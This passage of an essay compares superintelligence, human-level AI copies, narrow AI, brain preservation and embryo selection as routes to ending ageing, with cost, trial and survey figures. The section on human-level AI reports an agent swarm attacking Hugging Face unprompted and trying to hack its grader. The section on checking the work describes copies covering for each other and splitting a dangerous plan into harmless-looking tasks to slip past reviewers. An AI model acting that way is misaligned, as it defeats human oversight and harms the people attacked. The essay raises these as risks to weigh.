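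The total could be higher. A copy doesn't sleep or take holidays, so it can work 8,760 hours a year, while a full-time worker works about 2,000. If "ten times as fast" refers to each hour of work, the copies do about 44 million researcher-years of work a year. If there are 50 million copies, Amodei's figure, instead of one million, the total is 500 million without counting the longer hours. That is more than forty times what all human researchers do.

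Being able to focus the AI copies on one problem matters even more than the total amount of research they do. Human researchers study everything from bridges to medieval history, but the copies could all study ageing. If 50,000 people now worked on ageing (an invented number), ten million researcher-years of work each year would give the field 200 years' worth of work at its current rate every year.

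But it would not give the field 200 years' worth of progress, because each copy still thinks only ten times as fast as a person. Suppose that ending ageing requires a long chain of ideas, each building on the last, that people would need a century to work through. A million copies would need at least ten years, and so would a billion. Researchers could use the extra copies to follow more chains at once, but they would need faster copies to finish any one chain sooner.

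The same calculation applies to designing a starship, but not to the journey. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years to reach Alpha Centauri, whether a person or a superintelligence designed it.

### Whether the copies are already a superintelligence

A critic can object that this position is correct only because of how it uses the term "human-level AI". If a million fast copies of a human-level AI already come close to being both a speed superintelligence and a collective superintelligence, then the position depends on the kind of system it claims is unnecessary.

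The critic is right about large enough populations, but a million copies would be too few. In Bostrom's book, a collective superintelligence has to vastly outperform any existing system, and a million copies would do only about as much research as people already do. They also wouldn't meet the definition that Batin and colleagues use, which requires AI to overtake the whole of human civilisation. It is much harder to deny that 50 million fast copies, each as good as the best humans, would be a superintelligence.

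The label leaves open whether people also need minds that think better than any human. This matters to developers, who must decide separately whether to make more copies of a model and whether to train a smarter one.

The objection is much stronger against the claim that human-level AI is safe. One person alone in a forest is no great threat to tigers, but millions of people with ordinary brains have driven tigers out of most of their former range. A large population of ordinary minds can be very powerful, and calling it human-level doesn't change that. Amodei describes a recent example involving systems well short of what he calls powerful AI. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked. According to Amodei, individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its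 performance. He fears that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computers.

### Checking the work

Defenders of human-level AI can reply that people could still check what each copy does. A biologist can read another biologist's plan, follow the reasoning and repeat the experiment. If a quality superintelligence proposed a treatment, humans might not be able to follow even the first step. This difference is the best reason to think that many human-level AIs are safer than one superintelligence.

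However, people would have a lot to check. If reviewing research takes 1% as long as doing it, ten million researcher-years of work would keep 100,000 reviewers busy full-time for a year. A thousand reviewers could check only 1% of it in that time. Faster copies would make this worse. While a reviewer spends a week on one report, a copy running at ten times human speed would do another ten weeks of work, and one running at a hundred times human speed would do almost two years of work.

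A company could use some of the copies to check the others. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so a million reviewers might all miss the same error. They might also cover for each other. Some dangerous plans consist entirely of harmless parts. For example, one copy might order equipment, a second might write control software and a third might open an account, each for a plausible reason. A person who checked the tasks separately would find nothing wrong.

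Human review works best when a result is easier to test than to find. If a treatment makes old mice healthy again, other laboratories can confirm it without knowing how the inventor thought of it. Engineers can likewise test a new engine on the ground. Review works worst for choices that take years to judge, such as which line of research to follow, and for harm that appears long after a treatment.

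Careful checking also takes time. If a line of research has 100 steps and people take two months to review each one before the next can start, the reviews alone would take almost 17 years. So it is harder to argue both that human-level AI is fast enough and that people can check it than to argue either one alone. Someone who wants both has to decide which steps people will review and accept the risk on the rest.

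### Problems that many minds can't share

Even perfectly obedient copies of a human-level AI might fail to end ageing if the task needs one better mind rather than many ordinary ones. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves, although the team played far better than most of its members could have played alone. Searching for a drug combination is easier to divide up than a chess game, because each group can test its own combinations and report what it finds.

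Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue hundreds of them at once. But he also thinks that some have to wait for others and that experiments take a certain minimum time. So he can imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years, but strongly doubts that 100 years of progress could happen in one.

Large numbers can make up for some lack of genius. Suppose that a necessary idea is so unlikely that an ordinary researcher has one chance in ten million of thinking of it in a year. Ten million researcher-years would then give a 63% chance that someone thinks of it within one year, and a 95% chance within three. This calculation has three weak points:

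- The chance can't be zero. If no human-level mind could ever have the idea, extra copies won't help.
- The researchers have to think differently from one another. A million identical copies that start from the same place may all have the same thoughts. Amodei suggests training groups of copies for different tasks, which would help somewhat.
- Somebody has to recognise the right idea among a huge number of wrong ones, and that often takes an experiment.

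The need for experiments also limits what a better mind could add. Suppose people would need 100 years to end ageing, including ten years of waiting for experiments that have to be done one after another. If copies of a human-level AI did everything else a hundred times as fast, they would finish in 10.9 years. A superintelligence that did everything else instantly would finish less than 11 months sooner, which is a very small gain in return for a new risk to everyone alive.

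But a superintelligence might also need fewer experiments. If it understood the body well enough to skip half of them, it would finish in five years, and at today's death rate more than 350 million people would die in the 5.9 years between the two dates. The disagreement about ageing therefore depends largely on how many experiments a superintelligence could replace with reasoning, and nobody has a good estimate of that. Amodei thinks some things can only be learned by experiment, though he also hopes AI will design better laboratory models of the body.

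Whether human-level AI is enough may depend on how ageing is treated. Chinen considers AI that could design a new molecule for each cause of ageing, with almost no laboratory work, and calls this the "most fantastical" approach because the AI would have to understand the whole body far better than anyone does now. Replacing worn-out organs and tissues takes much less understanding, since surgeons only have to know how to connect the new part safely. Designing the molecules may therefore need superintelligence, while replacement looks much more like a large amount of ordinary work. Chinen is a sympathetic outsider to biology, so this is weak evidence.

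### Building human-level AI and stopping there

Some people conclude that developers should build human-level AI, then pause and use copies of it for medicine and safety research. They can believe that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing sooner and still think the extra speed isn't worth the danger.

A clear advantage of pausing at human level rather than earlier is that researchers would have powerful systems to study. Amodei makes a similar point about the 2023 proposals to pause AI. He thinks they made little sense because models were then so weak that using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models very informative, and thinks even one or two extra years of safety work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants to slow development and doesn't call for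 a stop at human level.

It's hard to say where such a pause would begin, because AI abilities are so uneven that there may never be a system at human level in everything. If a developer waited until the weakest necessary ability, perhaps choosing research directions, matched that of a good biologist, the model might by then be far beyond any human at programming, hacking and designing molecules. A workable rule would probably have to limit particular dangerous abilities and leave the others alone.

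The pause would also have to restrict what the copies work on. They could spend their ten million researcher-years a year on designing better AI as easily as on biology, and Amodei reports that AI is already starting to help build its successors across the industry. Stopping at human level therefore requires controlling how companies use their models as well as which models they train. Whether companies and governments would keep to such limits is a separate question from whether human-level AI could do the science.

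One attraction of a pause is that people could end it. If the copies worked on ageing for ten years and made little progress, that would be evidence that the problem needs better minds, and people could then reconsider superintelligence with ten more years of safety research behind them. About 620 million people would die during those ten years at the present rate. Spending ten years on the same test for starflight would do almost no harm.

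## The case for narrow AI, medicine and brain preservation

Some people think developers should not build even human-level AI yet, because ordinary medicine and narrower tools could save many lives at much less risk. They can still support building superintelligence later. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to hasten AI before he decided that alignment would not happen automatically.

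Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They accept that smarter-than-human AI could cure the diseases of ageing far faster than people could, which suggests that more people would die if it were delayed. But they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to kill everyone, including the sick and old people its builders hoped to save. They suggest that medical researchers instead continue working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with narrow AI to speed up the work. They also suggest preserving the brains of people who die too soon, so that future medicine could revive them.

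This argument depends on superintelligence being very likely to kill everyone. If the risk were small, a dying patient would probably do better if superintelligence were built soon than by waiting for slow medical progress, even if building it endangered other people.

### What Aguirre would forbid and allow

Aguirre would forbid only AI that is highly autonomous, very general and superhumanly capable all at once. He worries least about systems with just one of these features, such as a bot that bids in auctions by itself or a program that only plays Go. Systems with two of them are more useful and riskier, so they would need careful management. He would also allow general systems at human level but not above it, and larger systems built from parts that people can monitor.

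Aguirre's position therefore overlaps with the case for human-level AI. The main difference is that he wants people to keep making the important decisions, whereas Amodei's virtual biologist would direct the research itself. If a tool did act on its own, Aguirre would require its makers to guarantee limits on what it could do, which means giving a probability of failure and a good reason to believe the number. One way might be to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and he hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

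Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at narrow AI. AlphaFold, the AI that predicts protein structures, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. The world already has plenty of biologists and chemists, and he would rather give them better tools than build a million digital geniuses. He concedes that immortality would take longer this way, and considers that a real drawback.

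He also argues that people can always build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. The second claim is roughly true for a short delay. Ten years of deaths at the present rate would equal about 8% of the world's population, but forty years would equal nearly a third. The argument is much stronger for starflight.

Keeping the tools limited is a harder problem. Aguirre notes that improving any one of the three features tends to improve the others. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which need a lot of general knowledge to drive reliably, even though driving sounds like a narrow task. Research on ageing could be similar, since somebody has to decide which narrow systems to build and what to ask them. Human scientists can already do this, so human-level AI would add more of the same skill, not a better kind.

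### Wood's third option

Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, proposes ending ageing by extending existing biotechnology and AI, as an alternative to both certain death from ageing and a gamble on superintelligence. Wood is part-time executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which runs the mouse experiments he recommends, and his essay asks for donations to it.

The main objection to relying on ordinary medicine, which Wood sets out himself, is that it has had decades to work on ageing and has achieved very little. Nobody has reached 120 this century. Eating less, known about since the 1930s, is still the best way to lengthen the lives of normal middle-aged laboratory mice. The critics conclude that the body is too complicated for human scientists, and that people alive now will die waiting for them.

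Wood answers that many researchers have chosen too hard a task. They study how the body produces the damage that builds up with age, and try to change those processes without causing side effects. He thinks it would be easier to repair the damage after it occurs, for example by clearing out worn-out cells or partly resetting cells to a younger state. Single repairs have given modest results, but he expects many repairs together to do far better.

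His foundation is testing this on mice that are 18 months old and have about 12 months left on average. It aims to double that remaining time, which would be like 50-year-old people living to 110 instead of 80. The first experiment, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Their effects added up but fell well short of the target. A second experiment, now in a pilot phase, will use eight. Eight treatments make 256 combinations, counting no treatment, so testing each combination on 50 mice would take 12,800.

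Wood argues in an earlier essay, *Solving aging* (Mindplex, 2024), that a superintelligence would need such experiments too. Nobody has the complete rules of the human body, whereas AlphaGo Zero was given the complete rules of Go and could learn without any human games. It played itself 4.9 million times in three days and then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaFold depended on a database of protein structures that researchers had been building since 1971. Wood thinks that with the right data, an AI only modestly better than those of 2024 would be enough.

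This is a good answer to the claim that only superintelligence could make progress, but it doesn't show that repair will work. Wood writes that even partial success in mice would be "decisive evidence" against the claim that ageing is intractable without superintelligence. That is too strong, because many treatments that help mice fail in people.

Wood's own timetable is also slow for people who are already old. He expects success in mice by the end of 2030, probably in a third experiment. In his scenario, treatments would make people with a biological age of 60 or more at least five years younger by 2035, and at least ten years younger by 2040. Someone who was 60 in 2035 would have the body of a 55-year-old, and would still have it at 65. That is roughly longevity escape velocity, at least for those five years. But Wood calls the dates illustrative. Even if they are right, more than 800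 million people will die before 2040 at the present rate.

Wood also thinks that despair about ageing makes people more willing to accept risks from AI, so a success in mice would make AI development more careful. He bases this on arguments he has often heard, and grants that profit, prestige and rivalry between countries matter too.

### How brain preservation works

Brain preservation has four stages:

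1. A team gets preservatives into the brain before it decays.
2. The preservatives hold the brain's structure in place.
3. The team stores the brain or the whole body in the cold.
4. People in the future revive the person, if they ever learn how.

The team has very little time for the first stage, pumping preservatives through the blood vessels, because the vessels soon stop working after the heart stops. According to *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, obstructions form inside the vessels, the surrounding cells swell, and the vessel walls contract and break down. Song, in *Less Dead*, an account of her company Nectome's method, puts the limit at twelve minutes after a quick respiratory death. Nectome therefore accepts only terminally ill clients who use medical aid in dying, so that the surgeons can be ready to begin as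 soon as the client is declared legally dead.

The two main ways to do the second stage are chemical fixation and vitrification. Chemical fixation uses aldehydes such as formaldehyde to link proteins together, which stops them decaying. Vitrification replaces much of the water with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants and cools the tissue until it hardens into a glass without ice crystals. But cryoprotectants draw water out of the brain, which shrinks and distorts the cells. Song's method fixes the brain first, which gives the team time to add cryoprotectants slowly.

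Traditional cryonics then stores people in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Nectome plans to store whole bodies at −32 °C, which is much cheaper.

No one knows how to revive a preserved person. Future doctors might repair the body and restart it, or scan the brain and run it as an emulation. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap, describes a continuing dispute about how much of the brain's inner workings an emulation would have to copy.

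### What researchers have preserved so far

The best evidence for brain preservation is an experiment on a pig. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song describes how the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days. He put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them, and later took the microscope images himself. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, judged that they could trace the connections between neurons, and Song won the large-mammal prize from Hayworth's foundation in 2018. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of the methods, found no other technique that had both preserved a mammal's wiring and had an accepted argument that the wiring would last a century.

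However, Song began work on the pig while its heart was still beating, which the law does not allow with people. Adapting the method to begin after death took her nine years. Andrew Critch, who co-founded a grant-making fund, watched her wait five minutes after a rat's heart stopped and then preserve its brain. She kept half of the brain at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C for twelve hours. After picking slices at random and consulting several neuroscientists, Critch concluded that both halves were traceable. Results in pigs have been mixed. A commenter under *Less Dead* pointed out that Nectome's study used only five pigs, that the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube, and that the study had not been peer reviewed.

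Results in people are worse. Song's best human result came from a 46-year-old man whose body she began to preserve about 90 minutes after he died. Hayworth didn't think the images were traceable, and the preservatives had not reached some regions. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman autopsied 20 hours after her death. Pathologists could still see synapses in her fixed brain, but the tissue was full of small holes. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a forum review of experiments with cryoprotectants, discusses samples from a 73-year-old cancer patient whose brain was seriously injured by lack of blood before preservation began. All three brains missed the short window that Song considers necessary, so they are weak evidence about how well her method works within it.

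Preserving the brain's structure is also different from making it work again. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) vitrified slices of the mouse hippocampus, which is important for memory. The neurons became active again when the slices were rewarmed after up to a week. In one circuit, repeated stimulation strengthened the connections by 38%, compared with 58% in slices that had never been vitrified, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is impressive because scientists think brains learn through this kind of strengthening. But the slices were only a third of a millimetre thick, and the experiment did not test whether the mice's old memories had survived.

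*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports one test in which worms still showed learned behaviour after scientists cryopreserved and revived them. No independent group has repeated the experiment, and these worms have about 300 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain.

Experts are unsure whether preserving a brain's structure is enough to preserve its memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but they reached no consensus on which physical details matter. Their median estimate was a 40% chance that present methods, under ideal conditions, would preserve a brain well enough for at least one possible method of revival.

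The same researchers then asked 334 American doctors about a patient whose brain looked intact down to the synapses. The doctors' median estimate of the chance that enough information remained was 25.5% (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*). Two of the three researchers work for organisations in or close to the field. More importantly, both surveys asked whether revival might be possible, so the chance that it will ever happen must be lower.

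### Cost and use

Nectome's market price is $250,000, although Song offered early buyers a $100,000 price. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists chemical fixation of the brain, including cremation of the rest of the body, at $45,000 and whole-body preservation at $100,000. At $45,000 each, preserving everyone who dies would cost about $2.8 trillion a year. Prices would surely fall if millions of people wanted preservation, but many people would still die suddenly or in countries that don't allow assisted dying.

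Preservation organisations report that they have preserved only several hundred people so far and signed up several thousand. About as many people die every five minutes as these organisations have ever preserved. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20% of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up and that 6% had decided to be preserved. Either survey answers are a poor guide to what people do, or something other than lack of interest is stopping people from signing up.

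Doctors may be more open to brain preservation than one might expect. In the 2026 survey, 71% supported giving dying patients a blood thinner to improve their preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 44% would allow the procedure to begin while the heart was still beating, as it did with Song's pig, and 29% opposed this.

### Whether preservation removes the urgency

If preservation works, a dying person can wait for a cure. For each client, Song plans to invest enough to cover 100 years of storage at today's cost. Spending 1% of that fund each year could then pay for storage indefinitely if the investments kept up with costs. People could remain in storage even if researchers took a century to solve alignment.

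But revival may itself need superintelligence. Borys Wróbel, Nectome's chief scientist, commented under *Less Dead* that aldehyde links are reversible in principle, but that reviving a fixed body would probably take nanotechnology about as advanced as repairing the damage from older cryonics methods would. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that could offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved brain too. Preservation would then only postpone the need for very advanced AI. That suits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want superintelligence eventually, but it's much less helpful to someone who never wants it built.

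Suppose a preserved brain has a 40% chance of keeping enough information, a 50% chance of lasting until revival is possible, and a 50% chance that people then revive it. The last two numbers are invented, but together the three give an overall chance of 10%. A dying person who cared only about their own survival would then prefer preservation to a rushed superintelligence only if the superintelligence had less than a 10% chance of saving them. Yudkowsky and Soares think its chance is lower than that, which is why they recommend preservation even to people who would risk everyone else's life for their own immortality. Someone who put the danger from superintelligence at 20% would disagree.

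The same 10% would do little to reduce the deaths caused by waiting. If everyone who died chose preservation, we could expect about six million of the 62 million people who die each year to return. Only a few hundred people have been preserved, so the effect today is almost nothing.

One commenter under *Less Dead* raised the possibility that a hostile AI or government might revive people to torture them. Anyone who takes that risk seriously would have to weigh it against the chance of a good revival.

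### Making people smarter instead

Solving ageing, revival and alignment may take more intelligence than people have now. Some critics of superintelligence would rather solve these problems by making people smarter. An enhanced person would probably still have human values, while nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI such values. Enhanced scientists could work on ageing directly, or solve alignment first so that humanity could build superintelligence safely.

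Embryo selection is the most practical method at present. A couple using IVF could test ten embryos and choose the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. The gain would be small. Suppose a genetic score explains 10% of the variation in IQ across the population. Variation among one couple's embryos is about half as large, so their predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The best of ten would on average be about five points above the couple's mean. If a whole generation gained five points, almost three times as many people would score above 145, which could matter a lot for science. Editing many genes at once might add much more, but nobody can yet do that safely in a human embryo.

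Embryo selection is also very slow. A child conceived in 2027 would probably not begin research until the early 2050s, and about 1.5 billion people would die before then at the present rate. Many of today's 70-year-olds would be among them, so enhanced scientists could help them only if brain preservation works. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but no drug, implant or gene therapy is known to make a healthy adult much better at science.

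Critics also object that the children can't consent, that rich families would benefit first, and that breeding people for intelligence has an ugly history. Smarter people wouldn't necessarily be kinder, and some might use their abilities to build dangerous AI sooner. Aguirre argues that humanity could limit AI because it has already agreed to limit other things, including eugenics and the bioengineering of humans. Someone who accepts that argument can't just assume that enhancement would be an acceptable substitute.

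## What ending death from ageing requires

More intelligence, from enhanced people or from AI, would end ageing sooner only if a lack of intelligence is what limits ageing research. The limit could instead be too little data, too few experiments, or the long time experiments take to produce results. In that case, superintelligence might have little advantage over human-level AI.

### Why ageing is hard to stop

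Ageing involves several processes, which no single drug could switch off. As people get older, their DNA collects mutations, and some of their proteins lose their shape and clump together. Stocks of stem cells run down. Some worn-out cells stop dividing without dying, and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Biologists call such changes the hallmarks of ageing, but disagree on how many there are. Chinen mentions counts of seven, nine and eleven, and adds that some hallmarks are so broad that they may have root causes of their own.

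The changes also make one another worse. Inflammation from worn-out cells can damage stem cells, for example, and a tissue with fewer working stem cells repairs itself more slowly. A treatment for one hallmark might therefore relieve several others, or the others might soon undo its effect. Researchers can rarely tell which will happen without testing the treatment in animals.

Because the risk of dying doubles about every seven years, curing diseases one at a time adds little life. If a treatment removes a share f of the risk at every age, the patient has the risk of someone 7 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) years younger. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in some rich countries, so a perfect cure for every cancer would give patients the risk of someone about 2.9 years younger. A treatment that halved the risk of death at every age would give them the risk of someone seven years younger, and one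 that cut it by 90%, 23 years younger. But their risk would still double every seven years. To keep the risk flat, medicine has to remove the underlying damage as fast as it builds up.

### Repair, reprogramming and replacement

Repair means removing damage after it has occurred, as Wood's foundation is trying to do in mice. Researchers already have ideas for repairing several kinds of damage, but they need more experiments, especially human trials, to find out which will work in people. For example, one company's drug cleared worn-out cells from the damaged knees of mice, but in a trial of 183 patients with arthritis, reported in 2020, it relieved pain no better than a placebo.

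Reprogramming is an attempt to make old cells behave like young ones. Nerve cells and skin cells have nearly the same DNA but use different genes. Chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, known as the epigenome, help control which genes a cell uses. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory turned adult mouse cells back into stem cells by adding four genes. Partial reprogramming uses some of these genes for a short time, to make a cell younger without changing its type. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair thinks ageing is largely a loss of epigenetic information. If he is right, one kind of treatment could reverse much of ageing.

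Yamanaka's discovery also shows how thought can replace experiments. He started with 24 candidate genes, which make almost 17 million possible combinations. His team added all 24 to the cells, then left out one gene at a time to see which ones mattered. They repeated the procedure with the ten that did and ended up with four, after a few dozen tests instead of millions. Human intelligence was enough to find this shortcut, though a superintelligence might find many more.

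The first human trial of partial reprogramming began in 2026. Life Biosciences (2026), which Sinclair co-founded, announced in June that it had treated the first patient with ER-100, a gene therapy for two diseases that damage the nerve cells connecting the eye to the brain. A disabled virus carries three of Yamanaka's four genes into these cells. The company left out the fourth because of its links to cancer, according to Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial*. If the other three stay active for too long, cells can lose their identity, stop working and perhaps become cancerous. The company chose the eye partly because any harm should stay there.

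The trial will mainly test safety in about 18 participants, but researchers will also measure their eyesight. The treatment had restored vision in mice and then in non-human primates, but in late November it was still unproven in people, according to the newsletter writer Griffin (2026), in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*. Even a complete success would leave much to do, because a whole-body treatment would have to reach trillions of cells of many types, and a dose that rejuvenates one type might cause tumours in another. Researchers have the basic idea but now need many experiments, some of which must run for years to rule out cancer.

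Replacement avoids much of this complexity, but it lacks a supply of good organs. In 2025 an American lived for 271 days with a kidney from a gene-edited pig before surgeons had to remove it. Chinen expects AI to help with surgical robots but sees less of a role for it in growing replacement parts.

The brain is the obvious difficulty, because replacing all of it at once would not preserve the person. Jean Hébert, who now works at the American medical research agency ARPA-H, proposes replacing brain tissue a little at a time, slowly enough for the new tissue to take over the old tissue's functions. Testing this would take years even in animals, because the replacement must be gradual.

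### The data problem and the feedback problem

The evolutionary psychologist Miller (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, gives missing data as one reason to doubt that superintelligence would end ageing within a few years. AI companies trained their models on billions of examples of writing, art and music, but no comparable collection exists for the human body. Building one would require detailed molecular measurements from people of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and states of health, and privacy laws would make these very hard to assemble. Miller guesses that we have about 0.01% of the data we need.

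Miller's second reason is slow feedback. Developers can see within seconds whether a model has drawn a good picture, and then adjust the model. A treatment for ageing may take decades to show all its effects, including thousands of possible side effects, and he thinks the trials could not be rushed however cleverly the drugs were designed.

The data argument is the weaker of the two. No calculation supports the 0.01% figure, and nobody knows how much data a cure would take. Miller also assumes that AI would have to learn medicine the way it learned to write, from an enormous number of examples. Yamanaka had no such collection. He chose a few informative experiments and learned from the results. An artificial scientist could do the same, though somebody would still have to run the experiments.

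One commenter thought a superintelligence could gather the data itself by running trillions of tiny experiments on chips that hold living tissue. Miller replied that we don't have the data to run them, but the commenter rightly answered that the experiments would produce it. The commenter also suggested getting quick feedback from short-lived animals, for example by trying to make the worm *C. elegans* immortal. These worms live for about three weeks, so researchers could follow about 50 consecutive lifetimes in three years, compared with about one for mice. But animals that age faster usually resemble humans less.

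The commenter also proposed simulating human biology from the level of atoms, so that decades of a trial could be simulated too. Miller considered this hopeless, because biology ranges in size from molecules to whole bodies and in time from femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) to decades. Rough arithmetic supports his view. A human cell has about 10¹⁴ atoms, and such simulations usually advance about two femtoseconds at a time. If each atom takes a thousand calculations per step, simulating one cell for one second takes 5 × 10³¹ calculations, which would take a computer that does 10¹⁸ per second more than a million years.

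The commenter answered that nobody would have to simulate every atom, just as weather models don't include every molecule of air. That could work if scientists knew which details to leave out, but they lack some much more basic facts. Batin and colleagues describe a bacterium that scientists built with only 473 genes, 149 of which nobody fully understood at the time. Chinen recalls Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicting a full simulation of a cell within five years. Chinen is sceptical, but would be persuaded by a simulation that correctly predicted what a new drug does to the molecules in a living body, and would then expect an immortal worm before long.

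For human tests, the commenter suggested that a superintelligence could practise on the more than 20,000 bodies donated to science each year, or even repair and revive people who had just died. Tests on dead bodies could show whether a tiny machine can find a tumour, but not whether a patient would still be well ten years later. Miller predicted that the first several thousand living patients would die in "surprising and gruesome ways".

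Other people in the thread disagreed mostly about how long a cure would take. One agreed that real-world experiments might slow a superintelligence down, but expected a cure in "a decade at most". The same person doubted that the need for consent would cause delays everywhere, because China might let AI collect the data even if America didn't. Another commenter agreed with Miller that people wrongly infer from AI's success at hard mathematics that it will soon be able to cure death. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof almost at once.

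Miller directs his argument at people who want superintelligence, but slow feedback would also delay human-level AI, which narrows the gap between the two. He proposes spending the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into superintelligence directly on ageing, which he estimates would increase funding for longevity research at least a hundredfold. That would pay for a great many experiments and wouldn't depend on AI.

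### Thinking faster and choosing better

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. This is now known as Amdahl's law.

Suppose a new therapy takes 12 years to develop, five for thinking and seven for trials. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a human cuts the five years to half a year, so the therapy takes 7.5 years and arrives 1.6 times as fast. An AI that thinks infinitely fast still has to wait seven years for the trials, so it saves only another six months.

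The calculation assumes that the therapy works. If instead only one attempt in ten succeeds, and each attempt starts after the last has failed, success takes ten attempts on average. If better judgement raised the success rate to one in two, it would take two attempts on average. The table gives the expected time to a working therapy in each case.

| Speed of thinking | One attempt in ten succeeds | One attempt in two succeeds |
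|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 120 years | 24 years |
| Ten times human speed | 75 years | 15 years |
| Infinitely fast | 70 years | 14 years |

A slow thinker with good judgement finishes in 24 years, compared with 70 for an infinitely fast thinker with poor judgement. If superintelligence had much better judgement than human-level AI, it could save decades even without shortening any trials.

However, researchers can test several therapies at once. If ten teams each try a different candidate with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 65%. With 22 teams it is 90%. Many copies of a human-level AI could easily supply 22 candidates, so a rich enough society could use money and volunteers to make up for poor judgement. This approach fails if all the candidates rest on the same mistaken theory, or if researchers can't design the second attempt until they have learned from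 the first. Superior judgement would be most valuable in those two situations.

### An AI-designed drug in trials

The drug rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can do for the whole process. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs and mostly affects older people. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein TNIK as the target, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the molecule. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that such figures come from the industry itself.

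After a safety trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a trial in 71 patients in China. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the researchers randomly assigned patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and let them continue their usual medicines. The main aim was again to test safety. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that seven patients stopped because of liver damage, and that four of them were also taking an existing drug for the disease.

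The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports an average change of +98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) for patients on 60 mg once a day and −20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) for patients on the placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 ml large enough to matter to a patient. Coughing improved in the 60 mg group, but the overall results on quality of life were inconclusive.

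These results are promising but weak. Each group had only about 18 patients. The drug and placebo groups differed by about 119 ml, and combining their two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 248 ml for that difference. Chance could therefore explain the whole difference, although *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement over placebo statistically significant.

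A larger trial should settle whether rentosertib works. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced a 52-week trial with 320 patients. The trial will take place at 47 centres in China and will mainly measure how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Insilico treated the first patient in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial's leader expects approval three to four years after the start of this phase if all goes well.

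Insilico had chosen the molecule by early 2021, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would come about nine years later. AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years at the start. If it had found the molecule instantly, patients would get the drug only another 18 months sooner. This is very close to the invented example, and narrow AI was enough for most of the available saving.

There is less evidence that AI chooses better drug targets. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which is usually the first test of whether a drug works, about 40% passed, similar to the rate for other drugs, though very few had got that far. AI may be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate without yet being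 better at choosing what those molecules should act on.

People can choose drug targets better with better data. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that a drug was 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked its target to the disease. A good biologist can use such evidence, and so could human-level AI.

For a therapy that researchers already know how to design, the evidence clearly favours the argument from Amdahl's law, because trials take most of the time and speeding up the other steps would save little. For ageing as a whole, the share of attempts that succeed probably matters more than speed, so better judgement could save many years. But the known ways of improving judgement require only human-level ability. Superintelligence might find others, but no experiment has shown how much they would add.

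### Measuring ageing without waiting for deaths

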